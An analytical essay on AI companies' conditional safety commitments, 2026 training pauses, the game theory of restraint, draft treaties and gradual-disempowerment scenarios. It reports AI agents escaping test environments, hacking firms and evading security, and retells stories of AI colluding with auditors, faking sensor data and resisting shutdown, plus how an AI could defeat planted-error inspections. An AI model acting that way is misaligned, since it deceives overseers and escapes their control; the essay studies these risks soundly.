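Williams and Freund say their first reaction was rather negative. They think that without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks. Anthropic would have faced public scrutiny if it broke the promise. Keeping it would have shown that the company took the danger seriously and might have moved others to act. Publishing a report that the risk is unacceptable, with a justification for going ahead anyway, would not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

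Critics also object that if the problem is one of collective action and only regulation can solve it, as Anthropic argues, the company should have pushed harder for regulation. They say it could also have made more promises that were easy to keep, such as minimum staffing for safety work.

Anthropic had other reasons for the change. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level could trigger very expensive protections or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argued that the highest standard of security against theft was not yet possible and that sufficient regulation looked unlikely.

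Williams and Freund end up more positive. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise nobody will keep, and they value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain every three to six months why it is going ahead. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

They give too little attention to their observation that Anthropic has changed its starting point. It used to start with strong protections and lower them if its rivals were careless. Now it starts with weaker ones and raises them if its rivals are careful or far behind. If two equally matched companies both followed the old rule, they would start with strong protections and neither would have a reason to drop them. If both followed the new rule, each could wait for evidence that the other was being careful, and neither would raise its protections. The companies might have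 the same preferences in both cases, and only the starting point would differ.

### What rivals' frameworks allow

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, have safeguards that depend on what other companies do. Both added clauses similar to Anthropic's to their frameworks in 2025.

| Framework | When the clause applies | What the company may do | Limits on doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections | Lower its own protections | It must press the US government to act |
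| OpenAI, April 2025 | A developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | It must confirm that the risk has changed, say so publicly, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Not adopt its own | None specified |

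Google DeepMind presented some protections as recommendations for the whole industry a year before Anthropic did. Its reasoning was much the same, that these protections do society little good unless all the relevant developers have them.

OpenAI's clause is the most restrictive. If a careless developer appears, OpenAI can lower its standards only to a level above that developer's. But if every company has such a clause, a single careless release could lower standards across the industry, even if the others would have preferred to keep them.

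OpenAI's framework seems to have slowed the company at least once. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it slowed development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Later that month OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were still theoretical. The rewrite alone does not show that GovAI's fear of weaker commitments has come true, since OpenAI was also adding new safeguards.

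### Refusing the Pentagon

In the same week that Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, it refused the US defence department's demand to be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department had given the company a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. On 27 February, after the refusal, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its sales to defence contractors.

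OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night, an unusually quick replacement. The department therefore lost very little from Anthropic's refusal.

The restraint spread a little. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and it asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms. Critics replied that these limits mostly restated existing law, and within days OpenAI added stricter wording on surveillance. It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI would have asked for if Anthropic had not just drawn wide public attention to the subject.

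Anthropic survived the penalty easily. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article by 刘 (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The whole contract was worth about 0.3% of that. The same refusal would have cost a company that depended on defence work far more.

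This dispute is closer to a gradual failure story than most of the other cases, because a fully autonomous weapon makes a decision that a soldier used to make. Anthropic could refuse to supply its model for that purpose, but it could not stop the army from delegating the decision to another company's model.

### Withholding dangerous skills

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. It kept the model off general sale and gave access to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

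Anthropic gave up sales of its most capable model for a time, though it has not said how much they would have been worth. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic's disclosure about the model pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. The government was presumably reacting more to what the model could do than to Anthropic's caution, but it might have learned of the model's abilities much later if Anthropic had kept quiet.

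Four months later OpenAI had a rival model, Astra, and also slowed its release because of cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that by August both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first. OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic or responding to the same danger. Either way, Anthropic's restraint gave software maintainers several months to prepare, and OpenAI did not immediately cut that time short.

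The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026, because it could not restrict access to a model that anyone can download. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

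The commercial penalty seems to have been small, since the model still led other open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index in early December. The benefit may also have been small, because an attacker with enough computing power can train a downloaded model on the missing material, and 81% is still high enough to be dangerous. It is too early to know whether other open-weight developers will copy the method. But the case shows that a developer outside the leading American companies, and under pressure from them, can give up some of a dangerous capability without losing its lead among open-weight models.

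### The pauses of 2026

Developers also began to delay training itself. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of at least two companies, including the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic reported its own incidents that month, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions during a test.

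More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. They said intense competitive pressure meant that no laboratory could slow down alone. Within weeks, two of the four laboratories had slowed down.

On 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a new report. Four days later OpenAI announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. Some of this work had already resumed, but TechSpot reported that the largest planned run was still on hold. About two weeks after that, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue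 agent hacks*).

OpenAI announced its pause before Anthropic did, but the announcements don't show which company stopped first. Both were also responding to similar incidents and to the same letter, so the timing doesn't establish that Anthropic copied OpenAI. The safest conclusion is that neither used the other's pause as a reason to hurry.

OpenAI had more to fear from falling behind. 刘 reports that OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and that some OpenAI investors were disappointed. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitored. Even so, a delay of about a month evidently did not drive customers away. Astra was on the market by 11 September, and demand was so high that OpenAI had to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according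 to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

In September, OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models, after an internal model got around the company's security and reached the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November until at least January. He said the delay was to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work.

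Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". That is true relative to OpenAI, which had recently been level with Anthropic. But the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed one in early December, so the delay uses up less than half of that lead.

Investors did not seem to expect the delay to hurt Anthropic competitively. The company's shares, listed that month, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay, because rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had been circulating over the weekend and may have encouraged buyers.

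A smaller promise in the same announcement bears more directly on delegation. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days for a significantly more powerful model. If a new model made this research 20% faster, a 14-day wait would set the company back by a little over two days, and a 90-day wait by 15. Anthropic can easily accept the shorter delay alone, but it wants a law to require the longer one, which would do it more harm.

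On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Their proposals would apply to the industry, so they did not amount to a matching delay.

### How restraint can pay

Amodei calls his theory of why rivals copy good behaviour the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field.

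This is his account of his own company, but some other evidence supports it. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI by August, and the head of an AI safety nonprofit told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause. When skilled staff are scarce, a company that holds back can therefore lose sales but keep employees who would otherwise have left. A supermarket that keeps human managers gets no similar benefit unless its workers or customers care about this as much as AI researchers care about safety.

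The race to the top is also limited because it rewards restraint that people can see and like, and a company can show a good deal of that without slowing down much. Nolan describes Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told her that the field needed predictable and verifiable pacing rather than ad hoc decisions.

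### What company heads say they would do

Several company heads have said they would slow down if others did. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused, and he said he thought so. Amodei said there that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out. Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. OpenAI had gone further in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first.

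Taken at face value, these statements describe an assurance game. But Anthropic itself has described something closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Quartz (2026) reported that in June Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI, and warned that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" because whoever continued could inherit the lead. Perhaps Anthropic would not defect but fears that others would, though the other companies could say the same.

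The statements alone don't show which game the companies are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, every company wants its rivals to stop, so each has a reason to say it would stop too. An offer to let outsiders check is more informative, since a company that planned to cheat would want as few inspectors as possible. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They mainly assess safety, but they would probably notice a large training run that was supposed to have stopped.

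The answer also depends on how much restraint is proposed. Amodei thinks pausing AI development altogether is infeasible and undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Altman has likewise said that pacing does not mean stopping, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Both men might keep an agreement to slow down but refuse one to stop, even if everyone else had signed it. The companies could therefore be in an assurance game over a three-month delay but not over a ten-year one.

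### The convenience of having no choice

A company earning tens of billions of dollars a year has an interest in believing that stopping would achieve nothing. The belief lets it keep making money and describe this as the responsible thing to do. It is also hard to disprove, because a company that never stops for long can't find out whether its rivals would have followed.

The motives for restraint can also be doubted. 刘 quotes people who suspected that OpenAI's pause was marketing, or a cover for a training run that had gone badly, and notes that outsiders could hardly tell whether they were right. OpenAI was also short of computing power that summer, and a company in that position gives up less by delaying a launch.

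Self-interest does not make the claim false. ChatGPT did overtake the chatbots that Google and Anthropic had held back, and OpenAI took the Pentagon's business within hours. Anthropic has also asked for laws that would bind it, which a company looking only for an excuse would have little reason to do. Those laws would also bind its competitors, and a company at the frontier may find them easier to bear than one trying to catch up. However, Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

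Version 3.0 makes the excuse somewhat harder to use. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks its rivals already pose, it must publish an analysis of those rivals and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and a separate trust must approve it. But Anthropic still writes the analysis itself, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

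Claims of having no choice can go out of date quickly. In February, Karnofsky thought sufficient regulation was unlikely. By the end of November, the White House had backed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, OpenAI was proposing shared standards, and Amodei was outlining a law to control the pace of frontier AI development. Anthropic had said it could not commit to following the strictest safeguards alone, but by then it had delayed its own training twice. Both delays were short, and the second had only just begun, so the company did not know how long it could hold back before its customers left.

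## What agreement would have been needed, and among whom

Several heads of AI companies say they would slow down if their rivals did. An agreement to do so would have to specify who joins, what they stop doing, how the others would notice a breach and what would happen after one. These terms are fairly easy to settle for a pause in training, because only a few developers train the leading models. In the gradual failure stories, however, people lose control mostly through the way millions of organisations use AI, so an agreement among developers would leave out most of the actors who matter.

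### What each story would have required

Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest remedies, but none of them drafts an agreement. Much of the table is therefore inferred from what goes wrong in their stories.

| | Christiano | Critch | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | The United States and China, each binding its own companies and armed forces | Firms in every industry that could run without people, their banks, and any country they could move to | Enough countries that a firm would lose important markets by ignoring the rules |
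| Act restrained | Letting AI pursue a target by means that no independent expert can explain | Making deals and running companies without human review | Leaving critical decisions to AI, letting AI own assets, and leaving its revenue untaxed |
| How a breach would show | Inspectors ask for an explanation and cannot follow it | Payment records and logs of who approved what | Statistics on AI's share of decisions and spending |
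| What would follow | The system stands idle until someone can explain it | Charges that cancel the savings, then exclusion from banks and markets | Back taxes and border charges |

In *What failure looks like*, the trouble comes from AI that pursues measurable stand-ins for what people want. An agreement could ban leaving a target to an AI system once outside experts can no longer explain how the system meets it. It could not ban targets altogether, since every shop counts its sales and every police force counts crimes. Early in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, people could still have left the new factories idle while experts worked out what was going on. The United States and China would have had to do this together, because either would have fallen behind militarily by doing it alone.

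In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch does not define the "tolerable level" to which he would reduce competitive pressure, and says that researchers still need to work it out for each domain. Pressure might count as tolerable if a firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions can stay in business. Suppose a retailer has sales of 100 and costs of 97, of which 5 pays for human review. If its competitors drop the review and cut their prices by 5, the retailer has to match them and loses 2. If competitors that skip review were charged 3, they could cut prices by only 2, and the retailer would still face some pressure but make a profit of 1.

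Kulveit and colleagues list several measures that an agreement could contain. Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI systems from owning assets or trading in markets. Progressive taxes on AI revenue could support people and subsidise human work in important sectors. To check compliance, governments could use some of the statistics they propose for measuring disempowerment, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI and the amount AI spends without supervision. Kulveit and colleagues name no penalty for a breach, but they warn that the more value is lost by following a limit, the more firms will want to get around it.

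The number of countries needed depends on how much firms gain by ignoring the limits. If a firm earns 10 on each sale with human review and 12 without, it earns more by complying if it would otherwise lose more than a sixth of its sales. A few large markets could therefore be enough to make an exporter comply. A firm that sells only in its own country has no foreign sales to lose, so that country's government would have to join.

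### Five conditions for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) ask when AI companies would keep to a shared safety standard even though each could move faster by neglecting it. They note that these companies would still compete on everything else. They model two companies that each either cooperate or defect, and identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely.

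The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Two firms each get 7 if both hold back and 0 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets −3 and the other gets 5. A firm should hold back if it is more than 60% confident that the other will. The table shows how each condition changes this result.

| Condition | Example of a change | Confidence a firm needs |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Inspections raise its confidence from 50% to 70% | Still 60%, but the firm now has it |
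| Shared upside | Joint restraint is worth 9 instead of 7 | 43% |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone costs 1 instead of 3 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Carrying on alone is worth 2 instead of 5 | 37.5% |
| Shared downside | If neither holds back, each loses 2 | 33% |

The last change helps less if one careless firm is enough to cause the harm. Both firms would then lose the 2 whenever either carried on, and the confidence needed would be 43%.

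Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, although they too profit from being first. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive to sell. The same could work for delegation. If a bank had to pay heavily for harmful loan decisions that no person had reviewed, it would gain less by dropping its reviewers while its competitors kept theirs.

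### When repeated play is enough

Firms that deal with each other year after year can sometimes keep an agreement without a regulator. Suppose each promises to hold back as long as all the others do, and to stop for good once anyone cheats. A firm gets *a* per round while everyone holds back, *c* in a round when it alone cheats, and *d* when nobody holds back. Its discount factor, *δ*, is the value it puts today on receiving 1 in the next round. By cheating, it gains *c* − *a* now and loses *a* − *d* in every later round, so it does better to keep its word if

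*δ* ≥ (*c* − *a*) / (*c* − *d*)

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with ten firms, *a* is 7, *c* is 9 and *d* is 0, so *δ* must be at least 2/9, or about 0.22. Even a firm that valued next year's profit at only a quarter of this year's would keep the agreement.

This assumes that the others notice cheating after one round. If they take *T* rounds, the cheat collects its extra profit for longer, and *δ* to the power *T* has to be at least 2/9. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the agreement would survive even if the others took 14 years to notice. But the discount factor also has to reflect the chance that there may be no next round, because somebody has won for good or people have lost control. If that chance is 50% a year, the discount factor falls to 0.45, and the others have to notice within one year.

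The agreement fails if cheating gives a firm a lead so large that its rivals can no longer hurt it. The firm then keeps getting 9 a year instead of 7, and cheating is the better choice at any discount factor. Askell and colleagues likewise warn that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game that companies play only once.

Cheating on an agreement is less of a problem when failure is gradual, because an insurer that secretly lets AI settle its claims gains a little each year and never becomes unbeatable. But its competitors might take years to notice, and they might not agree that it had cheated. Askell and colleagues observe that when an agreement is unclear, companies may have no definite breach to respond to.

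The threat to stop holding back is also hard to believe. After one of the ten firms cheats, the other nine still get 6 each if they keep holding back. If they carry out the threat, they get nothing and resume the delegation they had agreed to limit. A fine of slightly more than 2 would deter cheating without ending the agreement, but someone has to be able to collect it.

Askell and colleagues compare two American industries that tried to regulate themselves. People generally consider the nuclear industry's scheme, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care. One possible reason is that the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real sanctions.

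### Commitments that begin once enough parties have signed

A conditional commitment protects its signatories from holding back alone, but they have to decide how many signatures it requires. If the contract among the ten firms requires all ten, each gets 7 once it takes effect, but any one firm can block it by refusing. If it requires only six, it takes effect even if four firms refuse, in which case the six signatories get 3 each and the four outsiders get 6 each. An outsider always gets 2 more by staying out than by joining, so the signatories could bring in the rest with a trade penalty of slightly more than 2.

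Governments have tried both kinds of threshold. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until all 44 named countries ratify it. Several, including the United States and China, have not, so after thirty years it is still not in force. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's emissions. After the United States refused to join, that share could not be reached without Russia. Russia's ratification brought the protocol into force in 2005, but it did not limit American emissions.

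An agreement on delegation to AI would probably work better if it required members with a set combined share of world trade, rather than a list of named countries. If it covered armed forces, the United States and China would probably be the only indispensable members. Inspections should start before the limits take effect, so that members know what the others were doing beforehand. A member that breaches the agreement should be penalized, but its breach should not release the others. By contrast, a single careless competitor can release Anthropic from its promise to match careful ones.

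Firms also face a legal problem, because an agreement among competitors not to use a cheaper way of working looks much like a cartel. European law prohibits agreements that limit production or technical development, although it exempts some that benefit consumers. In the United States, good intentions are a weak defence. A society of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, ruling that the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

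Firms that want to restrain one another usually need a government to order, exempt or approve the restraint. American law protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a rule. Ten firms could petition for compulsory human review with much less legal risk than if they signed a contract to provide it, and one firm could draft the petition. The government could also enforce the rule, which the firms could hardly do themselves.

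### Treaties that limit training

Proposals for international agreements mostly concern the development of more powerful AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the full text of a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone.

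The United States and China would lead the coalition, because neither could achieve much alone. By the draft's estimate, an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the two countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

The treaty would restrain three things:

- **Training.** Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would have to approve and monitor runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the banned amount.
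- **Chips.** Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, and inspectors would have physical access to them.
- **Research.** Members would ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify.

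The agreement would limit research because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes 81 times as many. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could check on them through interviews and whistleblowers. If a country broke the rules, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its AI projects.

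*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that verification could become much harder if algorithms improve or developers learn to spread training over many sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) builds on the draft treaty but does not settle which research to ban. It notes that the choice of inspectors affects how acceptable governments find the checks and how many secrets might leak.

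A treaty like this would help in a gradual failure story if AI was still too weak to run companies and ministries. But it deliberately leaves existing AI in use. Scher and colleagues explain that limits on use would require "more invasive measures", which is one reason they want to stop before anyone has trained a system that is dangerous merely to run.

The treaty's limit on chips constrains the training of new models more than the use of existing ones. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to complete a banned training run, so the treaty doesn't require anyone to monitor them. But if they ran an existing model at 5,000 words a second, and each business decision took 5,000 words of reasoning, the model could make 86,400 decisions a day, enough to replace the managers of a large company without breaking the treaty.

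### Checking who makes the decisions

An inspector in a data centre may be able to tell whether chips are training a model or running one. Telling whether the model is advising a manager or replacing her is much harder, because the difference lies in what she does with its answers, and the computation may be identical.

Inspectors could use the company's records to check how quickly its staff approve the AI's recommendations. A loan officer who approves 400 applications in an eight-hour day averages 72 seconds on each, which is probably too little to disagree with the AI very often. Inspectors could also add 50 obviously bad recommendations to her queue, much as airports test luggage screeners by adding images of weapons to the X-rays. If she approved 48 of them, the AI would in effect be making the decisions.

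The number of firms is less of an obstacle than it seems. If one firm in twenty were cheating, and inspectors could recognise cheating when they saw it, they would have a 95% chance of finding a case by checking 60 firms at random. Foreign inspectors would therefore need to visit only a tiny fraction of a country's companies to discover whether its government was tolerating widespread breaches. They would learn much less about its army and intelligence services, which would be very unlikely to admit them.

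In the layoff model, an automation tax corrects an incentive that a voluntary pact would leave in place. Such a tax also applies to the use of AI rather than its training. A tax office can count jobs more easily than decisions, but a firm that kept all its managers on the payroll would owe very little tax, even if they approved whatever the AI proposed.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

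Governments have not come close to either kind of agreement. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the steps towards cooperation were important.

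*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements on their talks. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them a dialogue on AI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the talks are not specifically about machines far beyond human ability. The two sides agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November, but neither promised to restrain anything.

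In November, Trump and Xi Jinping went a little further at a meeting in Shenzhen, where they agreed that people must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both agreements include the two most important parties and limit what can be delegated to AI, which the draft treaty on superintelligence does not. But neither side has explained how the new agreement will work, so outsiders can't tell what would count as a breach.

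In one of the shorter stories in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically against any attack they detect. In another, people make the decision, but they have public orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. In both versions, a malfunction sets off a war that kills everyone. The details of an agreement would therefore matter, since the second version might well satisfy a promise to keep people involved.

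### Who would gain power from an agreement

Any agreement strong enough to work would give somebody a lot of power. The draft treaty would make the United States and China the first members of its governing council and bar countries that stayed out from buying advanced chips. It might therefore preserve the lead of the two countries that caused most of the danger. Within a country, a rule requiring human review could protect large firms, which can spread the cost of a compliance department over more customers. Exempting small firms would help them, but large firms might then avoid review by passing their decisions to small contractors.

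Scher and colleagues admit that a government could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that without a treaty, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people will control it. This argument is reasonable for superintelligence but weaker for limits on everyday AI use, because in stories of gradual failure no single company has taken power. Citizens in those stories would be accepting more surveillance to prevent a danger they could barely see.

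Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that their remedies also carry this risk. Taxing AI companies to pay people an income would protect people from the economy but make them more vulnerable to the state, because they would depend on the government while it no longer depended on their taxes. Officials enforcing limits on delegation to AI would also be tempted to use AI to read the decision logs of millions of firms, and so delegate the enforcement itself. An agreement would therefore need to bind inspectors and other public bodies as strictly as it binds companies.

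### An agreement that everyone keeps

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, the agreements fail even though everyone seems to be keeping them. The early failures are easy to understand. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory's AI colludes with the auditors to report an excellent quarter when the factory earned nothing. In a war game, drones corrupt a city's communications so that everything still looks fine from outside after they let the enemy take it.

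People fix each of these problems sensibly. They penalise AI systems for frauds discovered later, audit the auditors and add a hundred more cameras. When stray drones become a threat, governments make attacks easier to trace and hold the owners responsible. The attacks stop, so people know the rules work, but they no longer understand how. They also know the treaties between states work, at least in the sense that nobody is dying.

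For a while, watchdogs can explain which warnings people should take seriously, but later nobody can tell real warnings from false ones. AI auditors trained to be sceptical always report a problem they cannot demonstrate, and the others always report that all is well. By the end, the machines have seized the sensors and replaced the data with good news, and people are dead or powerless without any inspector having recorded a breach.

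Christiano does not think this is the most likely future, and the story assumes alignment is harder than he expects. But the story shows a weakness in any agreement that judges compliance by results. The test with planted mistakes has the same weakness, because an AI system that prepares loan files could learn to recognise the planted ones and warn the officer, who would then pass every inspection while still approving everything else.

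An agreement could prevent this kind of failure by limiting AI to work that people can check without relying on another AI system. Inspectors would ask an engineer to explain a factory, or a loan officer to assess some applications from scratch, and would shut down whatever nobody could explain. The rule would make factories simpler and decisions slower. The United States and China would each have to accept these drawbacks and believe that the other was accepting them too. People in Christiano's story avoid safeguards of this kind.

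## When an agreement could still have worked

An agreement that limits AI to work people can check has to start while people can still check it. None of the gradual failure stories gives a date for the last chance to agree, but each describes a loss that people cannot easily reverse, and an agreement has to come before that loss.

### What people lose, and when

In Christiano's *What failure looks like*, people lose the ability to audit. They would need to agree while they can still judge for themselves whether a repair has worked. Once repairs also need AI, the inspectors have the same problem as the people they inspect. Christiano compares efforts to suppress influence-seeking AI to immune systems, and argues that these efforts work only while the suppressor understands more than the AI it suppresses. If the AI systems can outthink their human overseers, the overseers need AI of their own,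 which may also start seeking influence.

The chance for an agreement may pass without anyone noticing. Christiano expects people to know about the danger in general but to have trouble judging its size, so they may put off expensive precautions until they get a clear warning. His story does include small failures, such as an automated company that runs off with the money or a policing system that starts seizing resources when somebody tries to shut it down. But if people deal with every small failure promptly, they may never see a medium-sized one, and the first large failure could be one they cannot recover from. Military leaders might discover the problem only when they give an order and nobody carries it out.

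In Andrew Critch's production web, people come to depend on the automated companies to survive. Early on, a government could close the companies down and cause a recession, but later a shutdown would cut off food and water. The last chance to act comes while enough people can still run the essential industries themselves. At that stage the companies are still making almost everyone richer, which is why Critch and Russell, in a passage Kulveit and colleagues quote, call for "regulatory foresight" as well as coordination.

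Kulveit and colleagues' own story is about political power. They trace public schooling and the vote partly to governments' need for educated workers and willing soldiers, and note that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies about two generations after autocratic governments had invested in education. AI could undo these gains. A government with automated police might predict a protest and stop it before it put any pressure on officials. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

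Citizens who want an agreement therefore have to demand it while strikes still cost the government money and soldiers can still refuse to break those strikes. Governments might still reach an agreement after that, but their citizens could no longer make them sign or keep it.

### How one loss speeds up the others

Parts of society can correct one another, since governments regulate companies, voters replace governments and public opinion restrains both. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also do harm. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence the law and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from AI could do the same, and the money they made from weaker rules would pay for more lobbying.

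Using one part of society to protect another can also backfire. If a government regulates AI-generated news and entertainment to protect people from manipulation, its officials gain power over what citizens learn about the government. If citizens instead get more direct control over the government, anyone who can shape public opinion also gets more control over it.

An agreement on delegation depends on all of these parts at once. Workers and customers need enough economic power to influence companies, governments have to be willing and able to enforce the terms, and citizens need to roughly agree on what is going wrong. People slowly learned to resist spam and online radicalisation, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make ideas spread and change faster, which would leave less time to learn to resist the harmful ones. People might also be getting their news and advice from the systems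 they were trying to limit.

A rough calculation shows how this shortens the time available. Suppose people's influence over the economy, the state and culture starts at 100 points in each, and falls by 3 points a year. People lose half their influence in the seventeenth year. Now suppose influence in each area also falls every year by a tenth of the average loss so far in the other two. The first year's fall is still 3 points, but the tenth year's is about 7, and people lose half their influence in the eleventh year. Anyone who judged the pace from the first year would overestimate the time before that point by six years.

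If people act early, protecting their jobs should also help protect their political power. Kulveit and colleagues believe intervention is still possible, although they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the general problem in a 1980 book. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his view that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". In his example, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution.

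Suppose several countries could agree to limit delegation to AI in any of five periods. The expected loss in the table is the loss they think an agreement would prevent, given their evidence at the time. The cost of an agreement rises over time because companies reorganise around AI.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided by agreeing | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
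| Cost of agreeing | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Net gain | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
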